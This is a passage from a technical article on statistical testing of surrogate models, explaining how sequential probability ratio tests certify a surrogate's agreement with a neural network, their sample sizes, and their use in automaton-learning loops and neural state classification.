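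The gap matters more when the target is very high. Phan, Paoletti and colleagues (2018), in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems*, trained networks to predict whether a physical system, such as a quadcopter, could reach an unsafe state within a set time. They compared the networks with a simulator or a formal checker, so the networks' accuracy is an agreement probability. They tested for an accuracy of at least 99.7% and a missed-danger rate of at most 0.2%, with δ = 0.001 and α = β = 0.01. They first state the error bounds at θ itself, then introduce the indifference region as a small relaxation. In their results, they present each acceptance as a guarantee of the original target.

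Those acceptances support an accuracy above 99.6% and a rate of missed dangers below 0.3%. An accuracy of 99.6% means a third more errors than 99.7%, and a rate of 0.3% means 50% more missed dangers than 0.2%.

Two of their results show what can happen inside the indifference region, which here runs from 99.6% to 99.8%. The SPRT accepted a network for an inverted pendulum after 15,500 samples, giving it a "guarantee" of 99.7% accuracy, even though its measured accuracy on 10,000 test states was 99.63%. A network of the same design for the quadcopter had a slightly higher measured accuracy, 99.67%, but the SPRT rejected it after 1,400 samples. The test sets are too small to show which network was really more accurate.

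A tester who wants acceptance to support p > 0.95 can set p1 to 0.95. Keeping δ = 0.005 and setting θ to 0.955 does this and gives p0 = 0.96. The surrogate then needs a p of at least 0.96 to be guaranteed a 95% chance of passing. Reducing δ also moves p1 closer to the target, but makes the test longer.

### The probability that a verdict is right

The bound β limits how often bad surrogates pass the test. A β of 0.05 does not mean that an accepted surrogate is good with probability 95%, because that probability also depends on what proportion of the tested surrogates were bad.

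Take 100 candidate surrogates, of which 10 are good, with p = 0.955, and 90 are bad, with p = 0.945. With both error rates at 5%, the test accepts on average 9.5 of the good ones and 4.5 of the bad ones. Of the 14 acceptances, about a third are wrong. The rejections are far more reliable, since only 0.5 of the 86 rejected surrogates are good. Other mixtures give very different results with the same test:

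| Good candidates out of 100 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | Wrong share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 85.5 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 4.95 | 84% |

The figure of 5% is correct only when good and bad candidates are equally common.

An acceptance multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by (1 − α)/β, which is 19 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, so 9 out of 28 acceptances (32%) are wrong. This factor is the inverse of the acceptance threshold. It is practically the same after 280 draws as after 5,000, because the test stops as soon as the likelihood ratio of p0 to p1 reaches that value.

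Lowering β directly reduces the share of acceptances that are wrong. With β = 0.01, the factor rises to 95 and the test accepts, on average, only 0.9 of the 90 bad candidates, so about 9% of acceptances are wrong. Lowering α barely helps, because 9.5 of the 10 good surrogates already pass on average.

The example puts every bad candidate at p1, where bad candidates are hardest to reject. If the 90 bad ones had p = 0.94 instead, the test would accept about 0.3 bad candidates on average, and only about 3% of acceptances would be wrong. Candidates inside the indifference region but below θ pass more often than β allows, so they raise the share of wrong acceptances for anyone who counts every surrogate below θ as bad. To judge how far to trust a single acceptance, a tester therefore needs some idea of how p varies among the candidates, perhaps from earlier surrogates trained in the same way.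 This matters more when a team tests many candidates in turn and keeps the first that passes.

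## How many samples does the test need?

The number of draws an SPRT needs varies from run to run, even for the same surrogate. The average depends on the surrogate's true p and is easy to estimate. In the running example (θ = 0.95, δ = 0.005, α = β = 0.05), a surrogate that never disagrees with the network passes after 280 draws, while one whose p is exactly 0.95 takes about 4,100 on average.

### The average from Wald's identity

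The log ratio at the end of a test is the sum of all the steps so far. If N is the number of draws, Wald's identity gives the average of that sum:

E[final log ratio] = E[N] · E[step].

This would be obvious for a fixed N, but here N depends on the steps themselves. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a short proof. Step j counts only if the test reaches draw j, and whether it does depends only on the earlier draws. Step j therefore contributes E[step] · Pr[N ≥ j] on average, and the sum of Pr[N ≥ j] over all j is E[N].

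The expected step for a surrogate with agreement probability p is

p · ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)).

If overshoot is negligible, the log ratio ends at the lower barrier when the test accepts and at the upper barrier when it rejects. Its expected final value is therefore the average of the two barriers, weighted by the probabilities of acceptance and rejection. Dividing this value by the expected change per sample gives E[N], the expected number of samples. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the resulting formulas for p0 and p1.

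At p0 = 0.955, the expected step is 0.955 · (−0.010526) + 0.045 · 0.200671 = −0.0010225. The test accepts 95% of the time, so the expected final log ratio is 0.95 · (−2.944) + 0.05 · 2.944 = −2.650. Dividing this by the expected step gives an average of about 2,590 draws. The same calculation for other values of p gives this table.

| True p | Expected step | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|---|
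| 1 | −0.01053 | 280 |
| 0.99 | −0.00841 | 350 |
| 0.97 | −0.00419 | 700 |
| 0.96 | −0.00208 | 1,410 |
| 0.955 (p0) | −0.00102 | 2,590 |
| 0.95 (θ) | +0.00003 | 4,100 |
| 0.945 (p1) | +0.00109 | 2,430 |
| 0.94 | +0.00215 | 1,360 |
| 0.90 | +0.01059 | 280 |
| 0.50 | +0.09507 | 31 |

Overshoot makes the true averages a few percent longer for surrogates that the test often rejects.

### Why borderline surrogates take longest

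The test needs the most samples on average when the true agreement rate is inside the indifference region, because the walk has almost no drift there. A walk with a steady drift covers a distance proportional to the number of steps, but a walk without drift has to reach a barrier by chance, and its typical distance from the start grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

*A Simple Geometric Proof* (Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma, 2025) analyzes a test that tosses a coin until the numbers of heads and tails differ by c. The test takes at most c² tosses on average, and exactly c² if the coin is fair. In the running example, the typical (root-mean-square) step at zero drift is 0.046, so each barrier is about 64 typical steps from the start. By the same rule, the test needs about 64², or roughly 4,100, samples on average at zero drift.

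At zero drift, Wald's identity reduces to 0 = E[N] · 0, so it can't be used to find E[N]. The figure of 4,100 comes from a companion identity, in which the expected square of the final log ratio equals E[N] times the average squared step. Wald's first upper and lower limits on E[N] had a similar problem, as they were far apart when the expected step was near zero. He derived closer limits in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations* (1946).

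Phan and colleagues tested an inverted-pendulum network with a borderline p. With their settings, the formulas give an average of about 7,300 samples at p0 and about 15,200 near the middle of the indifference region, and their test took 15,500.

### Comparison with a fixed-size test

Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, give an approximation for the number of draws that a fixed-size test needs:

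n ≈ [ (z_α · √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β · √(p1(1 − p1))) / (p0 − p1) ]².

Here z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α (1.645 for α = 0.05), and z_β is defined the same way for β. In the running example, n is about 5,130. The SPRT's average sample size is 49% lower than n at p0, 53% lower at p1 and 20% lower at its peak. For a surrogate with p = 0.99, it is 93% lower.

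These savings at p0 and p1 are typical. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) studied Brownian motion, a continuous process that resembles a random walk with many small steps. They proved that when α = β, the saving is always between 36% and 75% and grows as the error bounds shrink. It is 51% for bounds of 5%, 58% for 1% and 64% for 0.1%. Even a saving of 70% requires an error probability of about 2 in 10 million.

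Unequal error bounds can make the reduction in draws smaller at whichever of p0 and p1 needs more draws. Suppose the tester in the running example lowers β to 0.01, to guard against bad surrogates, and leaves α at 0.05. The average number of draws rises from 2,590 to about 4,080 at p0, but only from 2,430 to 2,670 at p1. A fixed-size test with the new bounds would need about 7,590 draws at either p0 or p1.

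### Why no other test is faster at p0 or p1

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that if an SPRT has actual error rates α′ at p0 and β′ at p1, any other test whose error rates at those values are no higher needs at least as many draws on average at both. The MIT notes call this unexpectedly strong, since one might have expected that lowering the average at p1 would require raising it at p0.

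Wald had already argued for this result, but *Testing randomness* (2019) points out that he ignored overshoot. A similar argument takes any test with error rates of 5% and assumes that p = p0. Among runs that end in acceptance, the average likelihood ratio is β′/(1 − α′) = 1/19. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so the average log ratio of these runs is at most −2.944. By the same reasoning, it is at most +2.944 among runs that end in rejection. Overall, the average final log ratio is at most −2.650.

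Each draw lowers the log ratio by 0.0010225 on average, so no test can reach the threshold in fewer than about 2,590 draws. An SPRT without overshoot needs exactly that many. This average decrease is the relative entropy between the two hypotheses, which measures how much one draw helps distinguish them. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* relates this limit to similar ones for other sequential problems, where the limit is also the evidence required divided by the evidence per observation.

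The full proof has to deal with overshoot and is much harder. Pabbaraju and colleagues found an elementary proof for a coin whose probability of heads is either 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε. They draw any test as a grid with one square for each combination of head and tail counts, and colour each square by whether the test stops there and what it decides. They then recolour the grid a few squares at a time until the stopping squares form two parallel lines, as in the SPRT. No step increases a weighted sum of the error rates and the average number of tosses, except for one early change that can increase it by as little as they like. The 1948 theorem also covers agreement tests such as 0.955 against 0.945, but their proof does not, because these two values are not symmetric around one half.

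The theorem concerns the SPRT's actual error rates, not the bounds α and β that the tester chose. If overshoot leaves the actual rates below the bounds, another test can finish sooner by allowing error rates closer to the bounds. This is why the boosted test of Fischer and Ramdas could finish sooner than the SPRT in their simulations without contradicting the theorem.

### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

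The theorem does not cover values of p between p1 and p0, where the SPRT can need more draws on average than a fixed-size test. In the running example, this happens when the error bounds are strict. With α = β = 0.01, the SPRT's average peaks at about 10,000 draws, compared with 10,250 for the fixed-size test. With α = β = 0.001, the figures are 22,600 and 18,100. Smaller error bounds move the barriers outwards, and without drift the average length grows with the square of the barriers' distance from the starting point.

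Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss therefore asked which test has the smallest worst-case average number of samples over all values of p, for given error bounds at p0 and p1. Exact solutions require a computer. Novikov and colleagues solved several cases for yes-or-no data, including one with disagreement rates of 5% and 15% (p0 = 0.95 and p1 = 0.85) and error rates of 5%. The table compares three tests of a surrogate that disagrees with the network 8.2% of the time, the worst case for the Kiefer–Weiss test.

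| Test | Average draws | 99% of runs end within | Longest possible run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| SPRT | 72 | 269 | no limit |
| Kiefer–Weiss | 65 | 134 | 182 |

The improvement in the average is small. The SPRT's weakness is its long runs, which Novikov and colleagues call catastrophic. They also concede that the comparison has limited practical importance, because at such a p any of these tests accepts about half the time and is no more useful than a coin flip. A tester may still care how much computation the test uses.

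Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, is a simpler approximate solution. The tester picks a third value p* between p1 and p0 and tracks two likelihood ratios, p* against p0 and p* against p1. The test rejects the surrogate when the first ratio reaches its threshold and accepts it when the second reaches its own.

In the running example, with p* = 0.95 and a threshold of 20 for each ratio, Ville's inequality keeps both error rates at or below 5%. The test always ends by draw 11,364. A suitably weighted sum of the two log ratios rises by the same amount on every draw, whether or not the models agree, so one of the ratios must eventually reach its threshold.

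Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, went further and limited the average test length for every possible distribution of the data, including ones that fit neither hypothesis. If the test may not use randomness of its own, the best choice is a fixed-size test, because any sequential test would run to its maximum length on some sequence of results. A test that sometimes stops at random can do better, because stopping some runs early allows others to continue for longer, which lowers the error rates without raising the limit on the average.

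### The longest run and what a cap does

The SPRT ends with probability 1, but it has no maximum length. The MIT notes prove that, under either hypothesis, the probability that the test is still running after n draws falls at least geometrically as n grows. If we treat the walk in the running example as Brownian motion, we estimate that at the worst p about 27% of runs outlast the fixed-size test's 5,130 draws, 1% last longer than about 16,000, and fewer than one in a million last longer than 50,000. At p0, we estimate that about 10% of runs outlast the fixed-size test.

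In practice, testers cap the number of samples, which is called truncation. One example in the documentation of gsDesign, an R package for designing clinical trials, uses an SPRT capped at 25 patients. How truncation affects the error rates depends on what the tester does with runs that reach the cap without a decision.

One option is to accept if the likelihood ratio is below 1 at the cap and reject otherwise. In the running example, a cap of 5,130 draws would then raise both error rates from 5% to about 7%. A cap of 10,000 draws would raise them by only about 0.1 percentage points.

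The tester can also reject every surrogate whose test is unfinished at the cap. This can only remove acceptances, so β′ cannot rise, but it may reject more good surrogates. At p0, about 10% of runs are unfinished after 5,130 draws and 0.7% after 10,000, and α′ rises by at most that much. Rejecting at a high cap therefore suits a tester who is mainly worried about relying on a bad surrogate, because α′ rises only slightly. Alternatively, the tester can leave unfinished runs undecided.

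### Narrower margins and higher targets

Doerks and colleagues show that in the Brownian case the number of samples needed by both the SPRT and the fixed-size test grows with the inverse square of the separation between the hypotheses. Halving δ therefore makes both tests need about four times as many samples, and the SPRT's percentage saving over the fixed-size test stays the same. Throughout the table, θ = 0.95 and α = β = 0.05.

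| δ | SPRT average at p = 1 | SPRT average at p0 | SPRT average at the worst p | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 140 | 660 | 1,020 | 1,270 |
| 0.005 | 280 | 2,590 | 4,100 | 5,130 |
| 0.0025 | 560 | 10,200 | 16,500 | 20,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,400 | 63,300 | 103,000 | 128,500 |

For a surrogate with perfect agreement, however, halving the margin δ only doubles the number of samples the test needs, because each step is half as large and every step goes in the same direction. A narrow margin is therefore practical if the surrogate's agreement is likely to be far above the target, but it needs very many samples if agreement is close to the target.

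If θ rises while δ stays the same, the test needs fewer draws, because each disagreement is stronger evidence at the higher target. With δ = 0.005, the test takes an average of about 580 draws at p0 when θ = 0.99, compared with 2,590 when θ = 0.95.

But δ has to be smaller than 1 − θ, so a target very close to 1 requires a very small margin. If δ is always half of 1 − θ, the average number of draws at p0 rises from 580 at θ = 0.99 to about 5,900 at 0.999 and 59,000 at 0.9999. In each case, a surrogate at p0 disagrees with the network about three times during an average test. The evidence comes mainly from how rare the disagreements are, and it takes more draws to establish that they are rarer.

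### Rejecting at the first disagreement

As p0 approaches 1, a single disagreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by an ever larger factor. At p0 = 1, the factor is infinite and the test rejects at the first disagreement. Each agreement multiplies the ratio by p1. A surrogate with p = 1 can never fail, so α is zero and the acceptance threshold β/(1 − α) is just β. The test accepts after n straight agreements, where n is the smallest whole number for which p1^n ≤ β, or

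n ≥ ln β / ln p1.

For β = 0.05, this gives the following lengths.

| Agreement that acceptance supports | Straight agreements needed |
|---|---|
| above 95% | 59 |
| above 99% | 299 |
| above 99.9% | 2,995 |
| above 99.99% | 29,956 |
| above 99.9999% (one disagreement in a million) | 2,995,731 |

Unlike other SPRTs, this one has a maximum number of samples, and it rejects bad surrogates quickly. For a surrogate with p = 0.99, the first disagreement occurs after about 100 draws on average.

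The numbers in the table are all close to 3/(1 − p1), because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln p1 is about −(1 − p1) when p1 is near 1. Doctors know this relation as the rule of three. If none of n patients had a certain complication, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, and took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a surrogate and a neural network agree on all of 3,000 samples, their disagreement rate could still be as high as one in a thousand at the same 95% confidence level.

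This test rejects many very good surrogates. With 2,995 draws, a surrogate that disagrees once in 10,000 inputs fails 26% of the time, although its disagreement rate is a tenth of what the tester's 99.9% agreement target allows. To pass with probability 95%, a surrogate must disagree at most about once in 58,000 inputs. A tester can decide before sampling to tolerate one disagreement, which takes about 4,740 draws for the same β of 0.05. The surrogate that disagrees once in 10,000 inputs then fails only about 8% of the time.

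## How is agreement tested while a surrogate is being built?

People often build a surrogate in a loop. They train a candidate, test its agreement with the network, add the counterexamples to the training data and train the next candidate. The test therefore supplies counterexamples as well as a verdict. The loop ends as soon as any candidate passes, so each test is another chance to accept a surrogate wrongly.

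```
train a first candidate S on inputs that N has labelled
for round i = 1, 2, ..., B:
    draw fresh inputs from D and compare S with N
    if the test accepts S:
        return S
    add the counterexamples to the training data
    train a new candidate S
report that no candidate passed
```

### Learning an automaton from questions

Such loops are modeled on L*, an algorithm for learning finite automata that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* uses membership questions, which are about whether the target accepts a given sequence, and equivalence questions, which are about whether a proposed automaton accepts exactly the same sequences as the target. If the automaton does not, the answer includes a counterexample.

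Suppose the target accepts a sequence of a's and b's when the number of a's is divisible by three. L* first tests short sequences. The target accepts the empty sequence and "b" but rejects "a", "aa" and "ab". Two states are enough to explain these answers, so the first candidate is an automaton that accepts only sequences without any a's. The sequence "aaa" is a counterexample, because the target accepts it and the candidate does not. In the candidate, "a" and "aa" lead to the same state, but adding one more a to each gives "aa", which the target rejects, and "aaa", which it accepts. L* therefore gives them separate states, and the second candidate, with three states, is correct.

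Every counterexample exposes at least one missing state, so if the smallest correct automaton has n states, L* finds it after proposing at most n candidates.

We can answer a membership question by running the neural network on a sequence and reading the output, but we cannot answer an equivalence question this way. The usual substitute is random sampling, which Angluin compared with equivalence questions in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) gives the procedure, which draws at most r random sequences and returns the first one on which the candidate and the target differ, or "correct" if they agree on all of them.

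In the example, a random sequence of ten letters is a counterexample to the first candidate if it contains three, six or nine a's. This is true of 340 of the 1,024 possible sequences, so sampling finds a counterexample after about three draws on average. Later candidates are usually closer to the target, so their counterexamples are harder to find.

*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) explains that sampling tests whether the two models differ with probability at most some ε under D, rather than whether they differ anywhere. A positive answer is therefore "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the disagreement rate is at most ε with high probability. Statistically, the procedure is the zero-disagreement test, which needs 59 straight agreements to support p > 0.95 at β = 0.05.

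This test suits a target that is a finite automaton. A trained network usually has some behaviors that no small automaton reproduces, so L* can keep finding counterexamples and adding states until the surrogate is too large to be useful. A test that tolerates some disagreement lets the loop end earlier with a smaller automaton.

### Searching for counterexamples instead of sampling

Random sampling needs only the network's outputs, but access to its internal state also makes it possible to search for counterexamples. The algorithm in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) groups the continuous internal states of a recurrent network into a finite number of cells to form a rough automaton. It explores this automaton and the L* candidate side by side until it finds a sequence on which they differ, then runs the network on that sequence.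 If the network's output differs from the candidate's, the sequence is a counterexample. If the outputs match, the grouping was too coarse, and the algorithm refines it. Finding no difference shows only that the candidate matches the rough automaton, and does not bound the candidate's disagreement with the network.

In *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (2022), Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues learn a finite automaton as a surrogate for a recurrent network. A model checker, a program that can examine all of an automaton's behaviour, then looks for sequences that violate a property the network should have. This property guides the learning from the start, so the search concentrates on disagreements relevant to it. If the network behaves correctly on a sequence that violates the property in the surrogate, the sequence is a counterexample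 to agreement and helps to improve the surrogate; otherwise, the network has a real error. An earlier version of the paper, *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), reported that this method quickly finds short sequences that expose errors. Repeating a loop in the automaton turns one error into a family of longer sequences that may fail for the same reason.

### A loop that tolerates some disagreement

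Hong and colleagues built a complete loop of learning and testing for register automata, the surrogates that can store numbers and compare them with later ones. Their learner starts with 738 sequences labelled by the network and makes random changes to an automaton, such as replacing transitions or adding a state, rather than making queries as L* does. It keeps changes that improve the fit and occasionally keeps one that worsens it, which helps it avoid getting stuck. The search is not guaranteed to find a good automaton, so any guarantee has to come from the test.

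The size of this test, 600 fresh sequences with at most 30 disagreements, comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, is likely to stray from its expected value. For a distance t,

Pr[observed average ≤ expected average − t] ≤ e^(−2nt²).

A surrogate with p below 0.90 disagrees with the network on more than 10% of inputs. To pass, its observed disagreement rate must be 5% or less, which is at least 0.05 below the true rate. With t = 0.05 and n = 600, the probability of this is at most e^(−3), just under 0.05.

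Hoeffding's inequality is convenient because it holds for any distribution between 0 and 1, but it is very loose when disagreements are rare. A surrogate with p = 0.90 has about a 6 in a million chance of passing, according to the binomial formula. The test is therefore far stricter on bad surrogates than it needs to be, and it rejects good ones more often as a result. Allowing up to 43 disagreements in the same 600 draws would make both error probabilities about 1%. If 5% is acceptable for both, about 290 draws are enough.

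Besides testing agreement, the loop checks each sequence on which the two models agree, using an exact algorithm to look for a small change that flips the automaton's label. If the same change flips the network's label, the loop ends, because it has found a real instability in the network. If it flips only the automaton's label, the changed sequence is a counterexample to agreement, and the learner receives it for the next round. The loop accepts a surrogate only if it passes the agreement test and the algorithm finds no such change for any of the agreeing sequences.

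Hong and colleagues ran the loop 190 times, once for each combination of 19 classification tasks, two networks (a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network) and five definitions of a small change.

| Changes that count as small | Surrogate accepted | Network unstable | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number changes by less than 1 | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| All numbers may change, by less than 1 in total | 15 | 19 | 4 |
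| One number replaced | 2 | 35 | 1 |
| One number replaced, inserted or deleted | 0 | 36 | 2 |
| Values repeated or shifted in time, with a total change below 1 | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 142 | 10 |

The 38 accepted surrogates agreed with their networks on at least 95.2% of the validation sequences, with a median of 99.6%. Few surrogates were accepted mainly because the loop stopped in 142 runs (the middle column) when the network itself was unstable, and those runs don't show whether the surrogate agreed with the network. Of the ten runs without a conclusion, seven still had more than 30 disagreements after ten rounds, and three kept producing changes that flipped only the automaton. Among the 180 runs that reached a conclusion, only 36 needed more than one round, and the loop discarded 1,837 changes that flipped the automaton but not the network.

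For comparison, Hong and colleagues also tried RALib, an L*-style learner for register automata, with sampled equivalence checks, but had it learn the true classification rules instead of a network. RALib learned the 15 simpler rules exactly, each within 30 seconds, but failed on the three rules that need two registers. The random search reached at least 99.4% accuracy on 17 of these 18 rules. It got stuck at 79% on the other, which requires even numbers of both a's and b's and which RALib learned in four seconds. Well-chosen queries can therefore be far more efficient than random search, as long as the learner can handle the type of rule.

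### What an SPRT would save in this loop

An SPRT for the same task would use p0 = 0.95 and p1 = 0.90. With α = β = 0.05, each agreement changes the log ratio by −0.054 and each disagreement by +0.693. The test can accept after 55 straight agreements at the earliest, and each disagreement adds about 13 to the number of agreements needed. At the median agreement of 99.6%, it would accept after about 58 draws on average, roughly a tenth of the 600. The average is highest when p is near 0.928, at about 230 draws.

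Much of this difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality is loose. If the tester lowers β to 6 in a million, to match the true error rate of the 600-draw test, the SPRT needs about 230 draws at 99.6% agreement, which is still less than half as many.

The stability check uses the same sequences as the agreement test, so stopping as soon as there is enough evidence of agreement would weaken the stability guarantee. If none of n sequences reveals an instability, the share of inputs on which the models agree but the automaton is unstable is at most 1 − η^(1/n), with confidence 1 − η. With η = 0.05, this limit is 0.5% for 600 sequences and 5% for a sample fixed at 58. A tester who wants to keep the 0.5% limit therefore has to continue to 600 sequences.

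An SPRT could still save time on bad candidates. A surrogate with p = 0.80 would fail after a little over 30 draws on average. But those draws would yield only six or seven counterexamples, compared with about 120 from a full sample of 600, and the learner needs counterexamples to improve. The time saved in these experiments would also have been small, since learning took 92% of the running time and the stability check another 2.8%. An SPRT is more attractive when each comparison takes a long time, as with a very large network, or when each query costs money.

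### Why every candidate needs fresh inputs

The error bounds assume that the surrogate was fixed before the test drew its inputs. Reusing an old sample violates this assumption, because the learner has already used that sample to change the surrogate. Suppose a candidate has p = 0.90 and disagrees with the network on 60 of 600 inputs. The learner adds those 60 inputs to its training data and produces a new candidate that gets them right and is otherwise unchanged. The new candidate agrees with the network on all 600 inputs, but its true p may still be close to 0.90, since the 60 corrected inputs can be a negligible part of D.

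Holding the counterexamples back from the learner only reduces the problem. A tester who scores many candidates on one sample and keeps the best is likely to keep one that did well by chance. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment* (2026), on surrogates for scientific experiments, gives the rule as "Train on anything; certify only with clean oracle statistics" and calls for a new audit whenever anything changes.

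One sample can serve for all rounds only if it is large enough to detect every bad surrogate the learner could propose. There are about 10^23 ways to define an automaton with ten states and two input symbols. Hoeffding's inequality with t = 0.05 would require about 11,200 draws to keep the total error probability at 0.05. Fresh samples of 600 require fewer draws in total unless the loop runs for many rounds.

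Counterexamples found by a search are also unsuitable for the test, even if they are new, and belong in the training data instead. The search looks for disagreements, so its results are not random draws from D, and counting them would make p look too low.

### Dividing the error budget

Fresh samples make each test valid on its own, but the loop can still have a high overall error rate. If ten bad candidates each have a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The loop stops at the first candidate that passes, so this is also the probability that it returns a bad surrogate.

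To keep the overall probability at β, the tester divides β among the rounds. With at most B rounds, it is enough to use β/B in each, because the probability that any of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The tester can leave α unchanged, because a wrongful rejection usually just leads to another round.

Dividing β among the rounds adds relatively few draws because the number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/β. In the SPRT between 0.90 and 0.95, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.005 for ten rounds raises the minimum number of straight agreements needed for acceptance from 55 to 98. For the Hoeffding test, Hong and colleagues calculate that B rounds take ln B/(2t²) extra draws each, so with ten rounds, each needs 1,060 draws instead of 600.

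The experiments allowed ten rounds but used 600 draws in each, the number needed for a single round. With 5% allowed for agreement and 5% for stability in each round, the error probabilities add up to 100% over ten rounds, which leaves no formal guarantee. In practice, the guarantee of agreement still holds, because the true probability of accepting a surrogate with p = 0.90 is only about 6 in a million per round. The stability formula has no such margin, so dividing its 5% by ten raises the limit on unstable inputs from 0.5% to 0.9%.

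L* raises a further difficulty, since nobody knows in advance how many candidates it will propose. The standard solution is to give each round a smaller share than the last, so that the shares never add up to more than β. da Silva and Yovine use β/2 in the first round, β/4 in the second, and so on. In round i, their zero-disagreement test draws

n(i) = (ln(1/β) + i · ln 2)/(1 − p1)

sequences, where 1 − p1 is the disagreement rate to rule out. The formula follows from the fact that a surrogate with p ≤ p1 passes n draws with probability at most p1^n, which is at most e^(−n(1 − p1)). Setting this equal to β/2^i and solving for n gives n(i). For p1 = 0.95 and β = 0.05, the numbers are as follows.

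| Round | Share of the error budget | Straight agreements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 74 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 88 |
| 5 | 0.16% | 130 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 199 |
| 20 | 0.000005% | 338 |

Each round adds about 14 draws. Halving is simple but rather wasteful for long runs, because the late shares become tiny. Shares of β/(i(i + 1)) also add up to β, and they reduce round 20 to 181 draws.

### When the network is the surrogate

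The clearest direct use of the SPRT on a surrogate is in *Neural State Classification*, where the neural network is the surrogate instead of the model being approximated. Phan and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a physical system can reach an unsafe state, with a formal checker or simulator providing the reference answers. Such checks can be slow, while a trained network takes about a millisecond, which is fast enough to monitor a system while it runs.

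They tested six types of classifier on four systems: a model of a spiking neuron, an inverted pendulum, a quadcopter and a cruise control. Each classifier had learned from 20,000 states, about half of them dangerous. For each system, one SPRT tested whether accuracy met the 99.7% target and another tested whether the missed-danger rate met the 0.2% target, both with δ = 0.001 and α = β = 0.01. The missed-danger rate is a share of all states, including safe ones. Half of the test states were dangerous, so a rate of 0.2% means that the network misses 0.4% of the dangerous ones.

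| Classifier | Tests passed, out of 8 | Fewest samples | Most samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network, sigmoid units | 8 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| Deep network, ReLU units | 5 | 1,400 | 15,500 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 3 | 700 | 3,600 |
| Decision tree | 3 | 800 | 15,000 |
| Support vector machine | 2 | 200 | 6,600 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 300 | 28,500 |

The 48 tests used 183,600 samples in total, and only 3 of them needed more than 10,000. Fixed-size tests with the same error bounds would have needed about 15,700 samples for each accuracy target and 10,100 for each missed-danger target, or some 620,000 in total. The SPRT therefore used about 70% fewer samples, even though one borderline test took 28,500, nearly twice as many as its fixed-size equivalent.

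Nine of the 22 acceptances came at 2,300 samples. With these settings, the fastest possible acceptance takes 2,291 straight successes for accuracy and 2,293 for missed dangers, and the published counts are all multiples of 100. So the classifier evidently made no errors of the kind being tested for in those nine tests.

The error budget also matters here, because there were 48 tests, eight for each of six types of classifier. The claim that the sigmoid network meets all eight targets does not require dividing β among the tests. If the network badly missed a target, it would pass the test for that target at most 1% of the time. But because six types were tested, the probability that at least one of them passes all eight tests despite badly missing a target could be as high as 6%.

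Phan and colleagues also used a genetic algorithm to search for dangerous states that the network classified as safe, retrained the network on those states, and repeated the process. After five to ten iterations, the measured rate of missed dangers had fallen to zero for the neuron, the quadcopter and a helicopter model, with slightly more false alarms. For a model of a car's powertrain, the rate of missed dangers had fallen only from 0.33% to 0.15% after 150 iterations, while false alarms had risen from 0.48% to 2.89%. The researchers measured these rates on 10,000 states after each iteration instead of running the SPRT again. Zero errors in 10,000 states still allows a rate of up to 0.03% at 95% confidence. The earlier SPRT verdicts do not apply to the retrained networks, because those are new surrogates.

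*How to Learn a Model Checker* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2017), a forerunner of this work, reports 126 such tests on three systems. Only ten needed more than 10,000 samples, and 11 ended within 1,000. The only classifier to pass every test was a group of five networks that decide by majority vote.

### Sequential checks on other models

Sequential sampling has also been useful for surrogates of ordinary simulations. In *Formal Certification of Surrogate Models for Cyber-Physical Systems Verification* (2022), Esposito and Picchiami trained a regression model to replace the simulation of a water pumping system. Their check samples until its estimate of the surrogate's average relative error is accurate enough. It took 4,471 simulations on average and estimated the error at 1.14%. With the 1,000 simulations used for training, the total was about 5,500, compared with 60,600 for an analysis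 without a surrogate, and the time fell from six hours to 32 minutes. This check estimates the size of the error, whereas an SPRT only tests whether the error is above or below a limit.

More recently, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses an SPRT from earlier work on certifying AI agents, where each session counts as a success or a failure. The test needs about 58 sessions to distinguish a reliability of 0.85 from one of 0.95 with error bounds of 5%, and the paper compares this with 184 from Hoeffding's inequality. This comparison overstates the saving, because the figure of 184 is for estimating the reliability to within 0.1 in either direction, which is a harder task. A fixed-size test between the same two values needs about 90 sessions, so sequential testing saves roughly a third of the sessions rather than two thirds. The paper then replaces both methods with a certificate that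 stays valid even if a team watches the results and stops when they look good.

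## When is another test a better choice?

Few tests do better than the SPRT when the tester can name two levels of agreement and only wants to know which one the draws support. It is less suitable if the number of draws is fixed, if the goal is to estimate p, or if a confident answer about a borderline surrogate would be harmful. Most of the alternatives use confidence intervals, which become unreliable when testers keep recomputing them and stop when the result suits them.

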